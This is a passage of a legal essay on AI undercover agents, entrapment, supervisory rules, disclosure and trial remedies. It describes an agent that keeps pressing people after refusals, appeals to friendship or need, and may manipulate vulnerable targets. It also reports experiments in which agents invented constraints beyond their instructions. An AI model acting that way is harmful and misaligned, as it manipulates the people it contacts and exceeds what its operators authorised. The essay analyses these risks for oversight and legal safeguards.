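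Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, offer a more general answer. They argue that legal intent has never been a report on what happens inside a mind. Judges infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. On this *functional* view, a court can treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people behind the system responsible, without treating the software as a person. They propose five factors:

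- how far the system chooses its own means
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it or trust it
- whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did
- how risky the setting is, especially for vulnerable people.

A detection agent built on a language model could meet all five. Version C depends on the clerk's trust, the setting is a criminal investigation, and nobody scripted the messages.

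Two experiments support the first two factors. In one, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build server software and then sabotaged its work with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. It almost never just repeated a failed command, and instead tried other approaches. In the other, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

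An AI coding tool ran these experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human guidance, so the findings need independent replication. A missing file is also not much like a reluctant person. Still, an agent that responds to each failure by trying something else may respond to a refusal the same way. Given these results, an operator who sets no stopping rule cannot plausibly claim that a twentieth request was unforeseeable.

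Gervais and Nay suggest that releasing such a system into a high-risk setting without safeguards could even be criminally reckless, meaning that the deployer consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That would be hard to prove against an individual officer. Attributing the agent's conduct in an entrapment claim is much easier, because a court can stop a prosecution without finding anyone guilty of misconduct.

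Responsibility could otherwise be split among so many parties that none of them answers for the agent. The vendor trained the model, the police wrote the instructions, a contractor connected the system to police databases, and an officer read only the final report. For the clerk's trial, it is enough that the prosecution relies on what the agent obtained, and the police and the vendor can argue about fault afterwards.

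### What the supervisory rules require

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the use of an AI undercover persona, and no American, British or EU authority appears to have issued rules specifically for one. Existing rules apply imperfectly to such an agent.

| Rules | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Attorney General's guidelines for the FBI | Written approval, with a headquarters committee for sensitive cases. A supervisor briefs each undercover employee | Supervisors review conduct, and approval expires unless renewed | The FBI keeps records of approvals. Defendants gain no rights |
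| UK rules on covert sources | A senior officer authorises the operation as necessary and proportionate | One officer handles the source and another oversees the arrangement, with regular reviews | Independent inspectors can examine the records, and a tribunal hears complaints |
| EU AI Act | A ban on harmful manipulation covers selling and using a system. It requires no approval for each operation | The ban continues. Systems that the law authorises to detect crime need not reveal that they are AI | Regulators can impose fines. The Act has no rule on excluding evidence |

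The FBI told FRONTLINE, an American public television programme, that its operations are subject to "robust compliance mechanisms" and to oversight by all three branches of government. Its undercover guidelines, which the Justice Department issued in 2002 and revised in 2013, are detailed. Supervisors must tell undercover employees not to instigate criminal plans, and must report and discuss any improper conduct they find. But the guidelines bind only the FBI and those working under its direction, so a county sheriff who buys an AI persona may not be subject to any equivalent rules.

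The guidelines also assume a human under cover. An investigation normally becomes an "undercover operation", which requires stricter approval, after more than three substantive contacts between an undercover employee and the people under investigation. Several online messages may count as a single contact, depending on factors such as the gaps between them and changes of subject. That is reasonable for an officer who types for an hour, but an agent could send hundreds of messages in what looks like one long conversation. A supervisor should therefore count messages and days as well as contacts.

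The British definition causes a more basic problem. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a *covert human intelligence source* is a person who establishes or maintains a relationship with somebody for a hidden purpose, such as obtaining information, and software is not a person. One reading is that the officer who operates the agent is the source and uses the software as a tool, much as an officer might use a false profile. This reading keeps the safeguards, but it is harder to defend when the agent holds a thousand conversations that the officer has never read. The other reading is that there is no human source, which would leave the most intrusive part of the operation outside the rules designed for it.

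Parliament could remove the doubt by extending the definition of a covert source to cover relationships that an automated system maintains for a public authority. Until then, the police would be wise to obtain authorisation as if an officer were writing every message. They may need it to protect themselves. Since 2021, British authorities have had an express statutory power to authorise crimes by covert sources. If the agent is not a source, an officer whose software encourages an offence may be unable to rely on that power.

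Authorisation also affects whether a test is legitimate. In an English case from 1993, police left a van full of cigarette cartons unattended in an area with many thefts from vehicles. Lord Hoffmann later approved of this because it was an authorised investigation of an actual crime problem. He thought the same operation would have been an abuse of power if a single policeman had tried it on his own initiative somewhere without such thefts.

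But a breach of the authorisation does not guarantee the defendant a remedy. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a case digest from a London solicitors' association, records a 2007 appeal in which the defendant alleged that officers had exceeded their authorisation and entrapped him. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was right not to stay the case.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act covers some of the private conduct that entrapment law misses, because its ban on manipulation applies to companies as well as public authorities. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of seriously impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes significant harm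 or is reasonably likely to.

This is close to the definition of a manufactured offence. The words "aim or effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone intended the distortion. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or social or economic situation, which might include the clerk's debt.

Neither ban has an exception for ordinary police work, though the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. It is unclear how much the bans would prohibit in a sting. Every undercover persona is deceptive, but the clerk who thinks the buyer is real still understands what is for sale and that selling it is wrong. A regulator would have a stronger case if the agent had lied about the law or exploited the clerk's loneliness. The regulator would also have to decide whether a criminal conviction counts as significant harm to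 the person convicted. It does in the ordinary sense of the word, but a police force would argue that the Act is not meant to prevent lawful punishment.

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It exempts systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences", subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The exemption lets police use a secret AI persona where national law authorises it, but it does not permit manipulation.

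A charity or employer would find it harder to qualify, because it would need legal authority to detect crime, not just the desire to. A chatbot like Sweetie 2.0, run by a charity without that authority, would probably have to be designed to reveal that it was an AI, which would defeat its purpose. In this respect the EU restricts private detection agents much more tightly than the English courts restricted Predator Hunters.

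### What the defence would need

A clerk accused on the strength of an agent's conversation can remember some of it, but cannot know how the agent worked or how it treated anyone else. The defence would need more than the transcript:

| Material | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Every message from every persona, with times | Who raised the offence, and whether the agent continued after a refusal |
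| The agent's instructions, including earlier versions | What the operator asked for, and which limits it set |
| The model's exact version and settings | How the agent behaves when an expert runs it again |
| Training goals and contract terms | Whether anyone rewarded admissions or arrests |
| Messages that a supervising system blocked | How often the agent tried to apply pressure |
| The reason for contacting the clerk | Whether the investigators had grounds for suspicion |
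| Conversations with people who refused | How the agent handled reluctance, and what share of people accepted |

The exact version matters because a defence expert could run the same agent many times against simulated clerks and count how often it appeals to friendship or need. The expert can't do this if the vendor has withdrawn the model, so a police force should require the vendor to preserve it until every legal appeal has ended, or at least to keep it available for testing.

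The refusals matter just as much, because the clerk's agreement is much stronger evidence if almost everyone else refused the same approach. A prosecutor who discloses only the clerk's file hides, perhaps unknowingly, how many people refused.

People who refused the agent have a claim to privacy, and data protection rules normally favour deleting information about people who are not suspected of anything. But deleting their conversations would destroy the evidence of how the agent behaved. The police could instead replace names with codes, restrict access and let a defence expert examine a sample. This protects people less well than deletion, and they face the risk only because the agent contacted them.

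Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first draft of any official report they write with generative AI. Police should keep records of an agent's conversations with suspects at least as carefully, because those conversations may have caused the offence.

Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw an adverse inference when a defendant company controls an AI system but cannot explain its behaviour. Judges could adapt this to criminal cases by assuming that missing messages would have helped the accused. The police control the recording, so any gaps in it should count against them.

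### The case for secrecy

Police have a serious argument against disclosing all this. Once criminals know a persona's name, habits and favourite phrases, they can recognise it elsewhere. One disclosure could ruin a product that hundreds of departments use, whereas exposing a human officer usually ends only that officer's undercover work. Criminals could also exploit the agent's published limits. For example, if they learn that it stops after one refusal, they can refuse every new customer once and deal only with those who return.

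However, much of what the defence needs, such as a contract that pays per arrest, would not reveal a live persona. A judge can let defence lawyers and their experts examine sensitive instructions under an order not to share them. Criminals might learn about a stopping rule, but police already publish many rules for undercover work and still catch people.

In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the government refused to identify an informer who had bought heroin from the defendant. The US Supreme Court accepted that the government may normally keep informers' identities secret, but reversed the conviction because this informer was the only other participant in the sale and might have helped the defence. A detection agent is also the only other participant in its conversation with a suspect, but it cannot testify about what it did, so its records have to take the place of a witness.

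In *Edwards and Lewis v. the United Kingdom* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found the defendants' trials unfair. The trial judges had ruled on entrapment after seeing prosecution material that the defence was not allowed to see, so the defendants could not answer evidence that might have decided the issue. Showing the agent's instructions to the judge alone would therefore not always be enough to make a trial fair.

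Sometimes the police will have good reason to keep a method secret whatever the consequences. They can then use the agent for intelligence and look for evidence elsewhere, or drop the case. In 2017, American prosecutors dropped charges against Jay Michaud, whom they had accused of viewing child abuse images, rather than reveal the software that the FBI had used to identify him. Secrecy can therefore mean losing a serious prosecution. A vendor's wish to protect a commercial secret is a much weaker reason for it than a danger to victims or officers, and a police force can avoid this problem by refusing to buy a product that it could not disclose in court.

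### Acquittal, stay or exclusion

Suppose the defence obtains the records and they show that the agent induced the sale. What happens next depends on the country.

In an American federal court, a successful entrapment defense leads to acquittal. The jury normally decides the issue at the end of the trial, and the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. But claiming entrapment exposes the defendant's past to the jury, which is risky for anyone with a criminal record.

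In England and Canada, a judge can order a *stay*, which ends the prosecution without deciding that the accused is innocent. Judges can do this before a trial begins, but they may be reluctant to because it is a drastic step. *Regina v Haroon Ali Syed* (Gross, Davis and Garnham, 2018) concerned a man who had admitted preparing terrorist acts and received a life sentence with a minimum of 16 and a half years. He claimed that state agents had lured him into the crime. According to 6KBW, a London barristers' chambers, the judges found the English approach to stays compatible with the right to a fair trial in European human rights law, and his conviction stood.

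The third remedy is *exclusion*, where the judge keeps improperly obtained evidence out of the trial. English judges have a statutory power to exclude unfair evidence, and Australian judges can exclude evidence of an offence that unlawful police conduct brought about. If the conversation is the only evidence, exclusion usually ends the prosecution, as a stay would. The European Court of Human Rights requires exclusion or a remedy with a similar effect when police have incited an offence. In *Furcht v. Germany* (2014), it held that a considerably shorter sentence was not enough.

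Exclusion of evidence is the most flexible remedy when a private agent induced the offence. A judge who does not find the misconduct gross enough for a stay can still refuse to admit three weeks of manipulated conversation. The prosecution can continue if it has independent evidence, such as a payment for records that the clerk sold before the agent made contact. The weakness of exclusion is that the judge may decide to admit the conversation, leaving a jury to decide how much pressure is too much.

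None of these remedies helps a person who never reaches court. An employer can dismiss the clerk without a prosecution, although a British employment tribunal could consider whether the employer had acted reasonably. Volunteers who confront a man on a livestream have already disgraced him publicly, whatever a judge later decides about the evidence. Gahler warned that even an official sting can profoundly affect the families and friends of the accused. People who refused the agent may never learn that an agent contacted them, so they are unlikely to complain. Only a regulator or inspector with access to all the conversations could find out how the agent had treated them.
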